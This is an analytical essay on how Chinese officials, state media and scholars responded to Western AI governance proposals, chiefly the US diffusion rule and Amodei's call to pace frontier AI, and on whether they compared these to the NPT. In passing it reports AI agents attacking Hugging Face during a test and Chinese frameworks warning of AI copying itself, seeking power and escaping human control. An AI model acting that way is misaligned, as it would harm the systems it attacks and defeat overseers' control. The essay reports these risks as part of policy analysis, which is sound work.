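The Western drafts either offer China a leading place in a control regime or are meant to keep it out. Since 2023, Chinese officials have set out their general position on AI governance in a few documents, in mostly conciliatory language. Their replies to particular American policies are much sharper and contain most of the complaints about monopoly and hegemony.

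### The standing documents

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, Secretary-General Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN's climate panel as possible models. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked for the UN to have the central coordinating role but did not take up the IAEA model. He called for governance that put ethics first, kept AI safe and controllable, and reserved it for peaceful purposes. He also wanted people to be able to press a pause button at critical moments.

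Zhang then accused certain developed countries of building exclusive small clubs in pursuit of technological hegemony, and of maliciously obstructing the progress of others. This is at most an implied comparison with the NPT, because he mentioned neither the treaty nor its two classes of state. He also had a more immediate target, since Japan and the Netherlands had agreed earlier that year to join the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

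Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a day after the United States tightened its chip export controls. The initiative states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "have equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures, and exclusive groups formed to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also supports discussions within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

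That institution is the nearest thing in these documents to an IAEA for AI, but the initiative gives it no inspectors and no power over developers, and sets no compute threshold. The initiative calls for testing AI systems and managing them in tiers, but the tiers are based on each system's risk, whereas the NPT classifies countries by nuclear status.

China's initiative includes an equal right to develop AI, which recalls the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT. The NPT makes that right conditional on its prohibitions, which differ for nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. The initiative lists nothing that countries must give up in return, only general duties to keep AI under human control and to be prudent about its military uses.

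Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan calls for faster construction of data centres and computing capacity, help for developing countries that lack both, and common technical standards for computing power. Proposals by Miotti and Wasil and by Scher and colleagues would instead have governments count this hardware in order to limit it. The plan also supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which conducts inspections.

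Li told the conference that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. The organization was still a proposal when Xi promoted it again at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025, presenting it as a way to make AI a public good for the international community. A body for cooperation among willing members has something in common with the IAEA's promotional work but much less with its safeguards. It would not need a list of states entitled to build advanced systems.

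The language of public goods goes back at least to a Politburo study session in April 2025. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese politics, quotes the official readout, in which Xi promises to help Global South countries strengthen their technological capabilities. More recently, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), Xi has called for a global governance framework among those countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Such wide access is hard to combine with a regime modelled on the NPT's prohibitions, because a state cannot encourage everyone to download capable models while promising to keep them from most of the world.

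The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control is the most telling of these documents because it covers both nuclear weapons and AI, which made it the obvious place for an official comparison. It neither offers the NPT as a model for AI nor warns against using it as one. Its passages on nuclear matters uphold the treaty and discuss the IAEA at length. It treats AI separately, alongside outer space and cyberspace, as a new field that needs rules. There the government asks major powers to be prudent about military AI and to keep weapons under human control.

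### Three tiers of country

The United States came closest to creating classes of states for AI in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, would have sorted every country into a group that determined its access to advanced American chips.

The first tier consisted of the United States and eighteen close partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy chips with few restrictions. The third tier contained China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and exporters could not expect licences to sell chips to them. Everyone else, well over a hundred countries, fell into the second tier and faced limits on how many chips they could buy.

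The rule set those limits in total processing performance. Each second-tier country had a basic allowance of 790 million points up to the end of 2027, enough for about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A buyer could also order up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these orders did not count against the national total. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double its allowance. Companies that met strict security conditions could qualify for much more.

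These limits were real, but they did not ban advanced AI. Running at 35% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 66 days, so a second-tier country that put its whole basic allowance into one cluster could have reached the threshold that American law used for the largest models. Even 1,700 chips could perform about 5 x 10^24 operations in 100 days, more than Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-V3. The allowance would have become more restrictive later, as training runs grew and the country's hospitals, banks and start-ups competed for the same chips.

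| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |
| Access to advanced American chips | Few restrictions | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country to 2027, with exceptions | Denial of licences |

The tiers resemble the NPT in that a country's class determined what it could lawfully obtain, but they did not match the treaty's classes. Three of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states were in the first tier and two were in the third. Germany and Japan, which the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons, ranked above India and Israel, which have them outside the treaty. The United States alone wrote the list and could change it, whereas the non-nuclear-weapon states accepted their status by ratifying the treaty.

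China's commerce ministry objected on 13 January, the day the White House announced the rule. It called the rule an abuse of export controls and of the concept of national security, and complained that Washington was interfering in normal trade between China and third countries. This was an argument from trade law that did not depend on how many tiers the rule had.

The European Commission also objected to the rule, because only ten of the EU's twenty-seven members were in the first tier. When the Trump administration withdrew the rule in mid-May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". An objection to ranking countries therefore does not show that a Chinese writer had the NPT in mind.

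Along with the withdrawal, the same US department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. It first stated that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks of using them. According to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025), China's commerce ministry replied that the guidance was as discriminatory as before and complained that Washington was interfering even with Chinese companies using Chinese chips inside China.

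Two days later, in a statement translated by Bishop, the ministry went further and accused Washington of depriving other countries of "the right to develop advanced computing chips" and industries such as AI. It also warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the guidance an attempt at a complete blockade of Chinese chips.

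The ministry came closest to the vocabulary of Article IV in its May statement, where it described all countries as having a right to a technology that one power was taking away. The implied comparison is stronger than in the ministry's January statement, but the May statement concerned a restriction on buying from Huawei, not the three tiers, and the ministry named neither the NPT nor any class of state.

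Bishop also points to an article by researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. The article, whose title refers to the "Trump 2.0 Era" of AI containment against China, discusses the end of the diffusion rule and the large chip sales to the Middle East that accompanied it. The researchers evidently saw the more generous policy towards second-tier countries as still directed against China, which had been in the third tier under the rule and remained under chip controls after it ended.

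### What Amodei asked for

The second episode began on 12 September 2026, when a company executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the creation of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test that summer. He wanted enough time for companies to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm it, but he did not ask for a halt to training.

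His plan has three steps. First, companies would admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access much like an employee's, who check safety practices and report incidents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that these evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

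Embedded evaluators can be compared to IAEA inspectors, since both are outsiders who check an operator's claims. Amodei himself cites banking as the precedent, because supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. His inspectors would enter the leading power's companies first, the reverse of the order under the NPT.

He did borrow from nuclear history for the third of his four levels of possible agreement with China. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, the levels range from a ban on AI help for biological weapons to a full pause. The Indian Express lists testing of powerful models before release among the early measures, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) among the more ambitious ones. The New Indian Express column reports that he modeled the speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation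 Talks (SALT), in which Washington and Moscow negotiated ceilings on their own missiles.

Unlike the NPT, SALT treated its two parties as equals and required neither to give up its nuclear weapons. In negotiations on an AI version of SALT, the Chinese government would have the Soviet Union's position rather than that of a non-nuclear-weapon state. The columnist objects on practical grounds that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

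The offer to China came with conditions that Beijing could hardly accept. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. He wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that democracies would have room to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He expected the measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, and hoped this would make later limits easier to negotiate.

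Amodei's essay divides states into democracies and autocracies, whereas the NPT divided them by a cutoff date, which China had met. Dividing states by political system would keep China in the disadvantaged group for as long as the Communist Party governs it, however safe its AI became. Amodei also called for a global standards body, though he admitted that giving it "real teeth" would not be easy.

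### The replies from Beijing

On Monday 14 September, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the essay. The Korea Times reported that he said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI. He did not mention a monopoly, a club or hegemony. By the definitions used here, his answer contains no explicit or implied comparison with the NPT.

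The commerce ministry used much stronger language, but before the essay appeared. On Wednesday 9 September, it said that American charges of industrial-scale distillation of American models by Chinese companies showed that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI and "seeking to monopolize computing power". The quotation appears in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, a report on Amodei that correctly dates the ministry's statement to a few days earlier. Stan, writing for The Next Web, mistook the statement for a reply to the essay, wrongly implying that the ministry had accused Amodei himself of seeking hegemony.

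In an editorial on 13 September, the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editors said the real aim was to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and exclude it from global AI governance, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The NPT is a product of the Cold War, but in Chinese commentary "Cold War" usually stands for blocs and containment. The editors complained of exclusion, whereas non-nuclear-weapon states could make the opposite complaint about the treaty, which readily admits them and then restricts them.

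"Regulatory monopolies" is more specific than "hegemony". It suggests that whoever writes the safety rules can use them to keep competitors out, even if the rules are technically sensible. Chinese commentators made a similar charge against the NPT in 1968, though readers have to infer the similarity. Antitrust lawyers have the same worry about any industry whose leading firms help write its regulations.

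China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, published its editorial on 14 September, after Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call. The paper described their coordination as "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and said that a global framework for AI safety that excludes China "is not quite global".

Of all the phrases in this episode, this one most easily brings the NPT to mind, partly because people often call the nuclear-armed states a "nuclear club". The club in the sentence, however, consists of three American companies. The image does not fit the treaty very well either, because the NPT's drafters chose a cut-off date that had already passed and so knew which countries would qualify when they wrote the rules. The editors do not reject common rules but object to China's exclusion and want it admitted, whereas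 the Communist Party's newspaper rejected the treaty in 1968.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the China Daily editorial also said the companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It said China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and pointed to the talks planned between them. *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds the editors' view that American restrictions were moving to software because controls on chips and equipment had failed to stop China from developing competitive models.

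The experts Global Times interviewed focused mostly on commerce. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei contradicts himself by accepting that slowing AI will require China's cooperation while wanting to use restrictions to widen the American lead. The New Indian Express column makes the same criticism.

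Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, came closest to addressing the NPT's principle of deciding who may hold a technology. He told the paper that mature governance "is not about deciding who can develop AI" but about ensuring that humans keep ultimate control, whoever develops it. His remark could serve as an argument against an NPT for AI, but he did not mention the treaty and was talking about competition between the United States and China.

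Two days after the foreign ministry's reply, Global Times took its argument further. American officials had rejected a slowdown, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who saw the same purpose in both positions. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that officials wanted to uphold American hegemony while companies wanted everyone else to slow down. He did not expect any company to slow its own work. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the same companies were adding computing power and preparing to sell shares to the public.

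If critics describe both calls to slow down and refusals to slow down as containment, we can learn little from the accusation about the design of any proposal. They would object in much the same way to a licence, a threshold or an inspection agency, as long as the author was American. Some suspicion of Amodei's essay was reasonable, since he openly wanted to slow China more than the United States. But critics who use the same terms for a plan to restrain AI and a plan to race ahead are unlikely to be thinking about the specific bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

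None of these replies mentions the NPT, its two classes of state or the IAEA, although the essay itself cited SALT as a nuclear precedent. The objections in the ministries' statements and the Global Times reports on the essay concern containment, commercial self-interest and exclusion from rule-making. Chinese writers may well have made the comparison with the NPT elsewhere.

### The dialogue of autumn 2026

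The editorials on Amodei appeared days before talks on AI that the American and Chinese governments had planned for mid-September 2026, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. Officials from the two countries had held one formal meeting on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. China used it to protest against American restrictions as well as to discuss risks, and no series of meetings followed.

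After the summit, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Washington said both sides had agreed to the name, but according to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. China's statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

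The difference in names may reflect more than translation. OpenAI's founders and Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" for the technology they want an international body to restrain. A government that adopts the word in a joint statement moves closer to accepting that a particular kind of AI needs exceptional rules. By using "AI", Beijing makes no such commitment and can discuss chips, trade and open models under the same heading.

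Beijing accepted regular talks and an incident channel. Neither requires countries to limit their compute, apply for licences or admit inspectors, and neither ranks one country above another. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, five years before the NPT opened for signature. Still, the arrangement is somewhat at odds with China's standing documents, which give the central role to the UN. Kissinger and Allison had also wanted Washington and Beijing to talk first and bring in other countries later, which a government in Africa or Latin America could reasonably describe as an exclusive arrangement between two powers.

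The dispute over chips continued alongside the talks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline and restated his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Xiang had called this combination contradictory in September. Amodei's new proposals for American law include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

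### Public message and private belief

On the day Guo complained of fearmongering, China's Standardization Administration released an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The framework warned that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", and that the speed and direction of the technology might exceed human control. Amodei had given this as the first of his two reasons for slowing down.

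CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the warning to a September 2024 framework, which stated that the possibility of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power could not be ruled out. The September 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario. In May 2026 three Chinese government departments listed "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to improve their ability to block improper behaviour. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them.

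The objection to "fearmongering" is therefore to how Amodei used the danger and to the restrictions he attached, since Beijing does not think the danger imaginary. Guo was answering a press question ten days before a summit, while the framework was written for Chinese developers and regulators, to set out what they should guard against. Where the two differ, the framework is the better guide to what the state considers a risk, but Guo's answer better indicates what it would resist in a negotiation.

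The same weekend, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an essay that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Korea Times describes an essay, probably the same one, in which a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. A security minister has reasons to emphasize foreign threats, and Chen does not say in his essay whether he would accept international limits on such models if they also applied to China.

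China's domestic rules give a somewhat firmer indication of what Beijing might accept. They rely on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. According to CNA, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories would go well beyond these rules, even if inspectors also worked in American ones. Beijing would therefore have a reason to resist even an agreement that gave no state special privileges, and its complaints about hegemony could conceal that reason.

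From Zhang's speech in 2023 to the editorials of 2026, officials and newspapers repeatedly called for openness, inclusion and equal rights and opposed exclusive groups, which suggests an agreed message. Negotiators can expect China to object to a regime founded without it, and to ask for access to technology in return for joining one. Within two weeks of the harshest editorials, Beijing agreed to a hotline with the government it accused of containment, so it was evidently willing to agree to more than its rhetoric suggested.

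Chinese officials' silence about the NPT is hard to interpret. Officials who privately saw an American plan as a new NPT would have good reason not to say so, because criticizing the plan in those terms would invite questions about China's own privilege under the treaty. They can make the same complaint with terms such as "monopoly" and "club" without raising those questions. But they may also never have had the treaty in mind. Their public wording does not show which explanation is right. Chinese scholars, who can criticize the treaty more freely, have less reason to avoid its name.

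## Chinese academic articles on the nuclear comparison

None of the Chinese officials quoted so far names the NPT when talking about AI, but two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University do. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) mention the treaty twice in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), an article in a Peking University journal of international politics. This is an explicit comparison by the definition used here, though an unusual one, because they do not accuse any AI proposal of copying the treaty. They want people to stop thinking about AI in nuclear terms, partly because of what such thinking would remind governments of.

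The views they oppose are mostly Western. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to limit the release of the most capable models because he thinks misusing them could be as dangerous as misusing nuclear technology. Kissinger and Allison wanted to apply lessons from nuclear arms control to AI arms control, and Guterres called in July 2023 for a body like the IAEA. Su and Jia write that Guterres took up Kissinger and Allison's idea, but the essay they cite came out in October, three months after his speech. OpenAI's founders had published the idea in May. The error makes a technology company's proposal look like the work of Cold War strategists, which suits the article's argument.

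### Three differences

Su and Jia accept that nuclear technology and AI are similar in that both have civil and military uses, could cause a catastrophe, and developed during a rivalry between great powers. They think the comparison rests on a theory that power goes to the country that first masters the leading technology of its age, as Britain did with steam-driven textile production and Germany with chemicals. They prefer the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that a technology changes the balance of power when it spreads through a whole economy. They note that electrification took fifty years to raise productivity. On this view, controls as strict as those on nuclear technology would waste much of AI's value and widen the gap between countries with and without it.

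They first compare how the two technologies spread. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited range of uses, while AI relies much more on open-source work and nobody can fix its uses in advance. They say AI is more like solar power, borrowing a contrast from Denis Hayes, an organizer of the first Earth Day in 1970. Hayes thought that nuclear technology required a central authority, while solar power suited looser, self-organized management.

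This argument fits nuclear weapons better than nuclear technology as a whole. From the 1950s, governments deliberately spread reactors and training, and the IAEA's statute made speeding this up part of the agency's job. Nuclear control has always had to spread peaceful uses while preventing military ones, and controlling AI involves the same problem of spreading some uses while preventing others.

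The second difference is in what regulators know. Su and Jia describe nuclear risk as a case of "information asymmetry", in which an inspector knows what the danger is but not where it is. They describe AI risk as a case of "common ignorance", in which neither the regulator nor anyone else can foresee what will go wrong or where. They think this also makes cooperation harder. The nuclear powers competed with one another but could still agree that nobody else should get the bomb, while rivals in AI have no comparable minimum agreement.

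Of the three differences Su and Jia identify, common ignorance most weakens the case for a nuclear model. Setting a compute threshold requires knowing roughly how much computing makes an AI model dangerous, and common ignorance means that nobody knows this. Su and Jia do not draw this conclusion, since they discuss neither compute thresholds nor licences for developers.

The third difference Su and Jia identify is in how governments control the two technologies. They say nuclear risks call for a centralized system with strong authority, whereas AI governance has grown into a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies and rules with none in overall charge. The EU, the United States, Britain and China are trying different tools, including risk tiers, audits and "sandboxes", where companies test products under supervision. Su and Jia see no good reason to expect these systems to converge.

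Chinese comparisons between AI control proposals and the NPT make nuclear control sound simpler than it is. Nuclear control is more centralized than AI governance, chiefly because most states accept the same inspectors. But it is also a regime complex, made up of the NPT, the IAEA, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the test bans and the missile limits negotiated by Washington and Moscow, which have different members and rules. States could therefore copy one part of it for AI, such as inspection, without adopting the rest.

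### Two errors

Su and Jia then explain why people make the comparison anyway. Analogies reduce anxiety about something new, and specialists in international security have already used the nuclear one for cyber weapons and drones. Many scholars who now write about AI once studied nuclear weapons. One of their examples is Michael Horowitz, although in the same year he and Lauren Kahn rejected nuclear non-proliferation as a framework for AI.

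Su and Jia call the first mistake the disruptive-technology error, which is comparing AI to nuclear weapons because each stands out from the other technologies of its time. Two things can both be exceptional without resembling each other, and they think analogies based on shared exceptionality may be the most misleading kind. They say a sound analogy depends on similar underlying structure.

They expect this error to do harm in several ways. It strengthens the belief that AI is revolutionary and gives the technology a political meaning it would not otherwise have. It turns AI into a security matter, and technologies that governments consider vital to security tend to end up in secret projects with few participants. It also draws money and attention away from other fields, one of which may produce the next breakthrough. They point out that scholars doubted AI's importance until about 2022,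 so nobody should be confident of recognizing the next breakthrough.

In the first issue of a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China lists AI-driven autonomous weapons among technologies "comparable to nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology". Xu's comparison also includes computers, so it implies much less than a proposal for an AI version of the NPT would.

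The Cold War error is to treat the United States and China as a new version of the United States and the Soviet Union. Su and Jia object that the Soviet and American blocs hardly traded with each other and mostly played a zero-sum game, while the American and Chinese economies depend heavily on each other in a world with several centres of power. If politicians keep telling the public that their country must win a technological contest, cooperation becomes harder and an arms race more likely.

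They also note that nuclear arms control owed a good deal to frightening events such as the Cuban missile crisis, and that AI had seen no comparable crisis. This was a fair point in 2025. It has been weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though that incident was far less dangerous than the missile crisis.

### A race before the rules harden

Su and Jia mention the NPT in a single paragraph of their discussion of the Cold War. They first cite it as one of the agreements led by the United States and the Soviet Union that nuclear control mainly relied on. They say AI needs a more flexible arrangement with many kinds of participants, and that a nuclear model would reinforce the idea that great powers decide for everyone.

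The second time they mention the nuclear comparison, they warn that it easily brings to mind the NPT's limits on nuclear testing by countries that came late to the technology. They argue that this would give states a stronger motive to get ahead before the rules mature, which would waste resources and intensify an arms race.

The steps below expand on their one-sentence argument. A government hears that others want to control AI as they control nuclear technology. It remembers that countries that tested a bomb early enough kept their weapons under the treaty, while the rest had to renounce them. It concludes that its standing under the future rules will depend on what it has built by the time they take effect, and it speeds up its AI development. Its rivals notice and do the same, so a proposal meant to slow AI down speeds it up.

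Su and Jia's prediction that countries will speed up before a rule takes effect is about behaviour, so it could come true even if a proposal's author were entirely sincere. It applies to France or India as much as to China, and historians can check whether it was right. The Global Times, by contrast, was making a claim about Amodei's motives when it called his essay a Cold War playbook. Su and Jia do accuse Washington of containment in the preceding paragraph of their article, where they describe the diffusion rule as an attempt to isolate its main competitor, but that accusation does not involve the NPT.

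Su and Jia describe the treaty loosely. The NPT classifies countries by the date of their first nuclear explosion but does not regulate testing itself. Limits on testing come from the partial ban of 1963 and the comprehensive ban that opened for signature in 1996, each of which binds all its members equally. Su and Jia also don't mention that China was the last country to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. But China decided to build a bomb in 1955, long before anyone had drafted the NPT, so it was not racing against the treaty.

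Nuclear history partly supports the prediction, but the evidence comes from test bans, which governments could see coming, rather than from the NPT, whose cutoff date had already passed when it was signed. The United States set off more than thirty nuclear devices in Nevada in the seven weeks before a moratorium began at the end of October 1958. France resumed testing in September 1995, carried out six tests by the following January and then signed the comprehensive ban. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996 and signed in September. India prepared a test in 1995, while the ban was under negotiation, refused to sign it, and tested in May 1998. Some Indian strategists had argued that the ban would close the option for good.

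These countries already had weapons or, in India's case, had exploded a device. They were completing or confirming programmes they had started long before. Many states that were further behind gave up their programmes after 1968. Sweden ended its weapons research, Brazil and Argentina abandoned their rival programmes, and South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991.

If AI follows the same pattern, the prospect of a rule would mainly speed up the few countries and companies already near the front. Su and Jia write about states in general, but a government with few chips and no advanced model could hardly change its standing in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. Chinese internet companies rushed to order Nvidia chips in 2023 because they expected tighter American controls on sales, but they had no legal status to gain by buying early.

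### Chips and DeepSeek

The case against the nuclear model also depends on whether AI can be controlled at its source. Like Afina and Lewis, Su and Jia contrast AI with the materials for a bomb, which are scarce and can be monitored. They think the technical barriers to AI are relatively low and traditional tools such as export controls cannot fully contain it.

This is true of algorithms and of any finished model that people can download, but much less true of the hardware for training the largest models. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, but a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips.

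Some of their own remarks support control through hardware. They argue that regulators should target the important components through which AI spreads, rather than its final form and functions, because this would restrain disorderly development without removing the incentive to innovate. They do not name these components, though chips are an obvious candidate. They later observe that computing power was not a bottleneck until large language models made it one, and use this to show how hard such changes are to predict. It also gives regulators something physical to count for now, though a new method could remove the bottleneck.

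They cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a cheap and capable open-weight model in January 2025, as evidence that denial fails. They say that a technological blockade pushes its target to replace foreign products with its own, and call DeepSeek a typical case. They add that DeepSeek does not necessarily show China breaking through the American blockade, but that the model's open release is enough to show the blockade does not work.

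DeepSeek is not an example of replacing foreign chips. The company reported training V3, the base for its January release, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about eight weeks, or 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 was an American chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first export limits. Washington banned it in October 2023, after Chinese companies had bought large numbers. V3 also came out before the Biden administration announced the diffusion rule, so it is not evidence of how that rule worked. It is better evidence that early controls had gaps and that good engineers can do a lot with restricted chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

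Su and Jia are right about the open release. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, a government cannot take the model back by controlling chips. A treaty that barred most countries from acquiring such a model would be close to unenforceable, though it could still affect who trains the next one.

Su and Jia took DeepSeek's success as proof that denial is futile. Qi Haotian (2025), however, writes in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), an article in the same issue of the journal, that this success caught the attention of senior American officials and strengthened their inclination to compete with China and control technology.

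### Who chooses the analogy

Su and Jia describe two ways a historical analogy leads to a policy. Some people sincerely believe the present resembles the past and apply its lessons. Others already know which policy they want and choose the history that supports it. Su and Jia think both happen when people compare AI to nuclear technology. As an example of the second, they cite American hawks, who in their view promote the Cold War analogy to mobilize the public and justify a harder line on China.

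The claim is plausible, but they offer no way to tell a sincere believer from a strategist. People who want to negotiate with China rather than confront it also have reason to cite the Cold War, as Kissinger and Allison did, because Washington and Moscow signed treaties.

Su and Jia's own choice of analogies is open to the same question. To calm the public, they recommend analogies that do not themselves cause panic, such as the internet, biotechnology, electricity and the steam engine, and even aspartame and polyethylene, which they see as ingredients that aid other products. They also suggest food safety as a model for regulation. They are choosing analogies partly for their effect on public opinion, and their choices favour open development, which is also the Chinese government's policy. They anticipate this objection and reply that using several analogies shows that no single precedent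 fits AI. That is a reasonable answer, but it would also allow nuclear control to be one of the analogies.

### Risk levels, red lines and a regime complex

Other Chinese scholars discuss similar problems without naming the treaty. Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, tries to explain why two countries compete over some kinds of AI and cooperate over others. In Qi's account, it depends on how much harm an application could do and how easily people can identify the risk in advance.

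| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk easy to identify | Joint control: keeping AI away from decisions on nuclear weapons | Joint development: smart factories, farming |
| Risk hard to identify | Race and confrontation: autonomous weapons, cyber operations | Cautious separation: electricity use, entertainment |

Qi Haotian treats cooperation on dangerous but easily identified risks as defensive, since even rivals who distrust each other want to avoid an accident. Qi notes that scholars and officials were already discussing a hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow. When a risk is serious and hard to identify, each side suspects the other of seeking an advantage, so the two race each other.

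Qi Haotian's scheme would probably put superintelligence, which most of the Western agency proposals address, in the racing category. Su and Jia also give a reason to expect a race, but they argue that states hurry because they fear that rules are coming, whereas in Qi Haotian's scheme states hurry because neither side can see the danger clearly enough to agree on it. Qi Haotian's cause is easier to remove, since better testing and more data can make a risk visible and move an application into another category. Qi Haotian also shows that "common ignorance" is too broad a description of AI, because tests and audits can already find many technical faults.

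The article does not mention the NPT, the IAEA, licences for developers or compute thresholds. Its four categories apply to uses of AI, so China and the United States can be in all of them at once, whereas the NPT gives each country one status.

Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, proposes something closer to a control regime in the Fudan journal. Li wants governments to define "red lines" for risks such as mass casualties or the paralysis of critical infrastructure. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to suspend research and deployment immediately while third parties checked the model. Abnormal behavior would cross a "yellow line" and lead to closer monitoring and limits on use. The proposal would also prohibit specific acts, such as letting an AI copy or improve itself without human approval.

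Li mentions neither the IAEA nor the NPT, and says that controls such as prior approval could stifle innovation if governments overdo them. The thresholds are based on possible harm rather than computing power. But Li does not say who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or what access the third parties would need. Someone would have to enter a company and examine its systems, much as an IAEA inspector enters a nuclear plant, and Chinese policy has not gone that far.

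Li Yan also proposes a "relatively stable core governance circle" of countries that already agree on many issues. They would share information, align standards and test models together before attracting other countries. Critics in Beijing might well have called this an exclusive club if Washington had proposed it. Li's version does invite others to join and does not deny them technology in the meantime, but later members would join after the standards had been written.

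Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, develop the regime-complex alternative in more detail. They mention the IAEA once, without approval or criticism, as the model for a regulator that the UN's advisory body on AI was studying. They do not discuss the NPT, licences or compute thresholds. They focus on the organizations that already work on AI, from the UN and the G20 to technical standards bodies.

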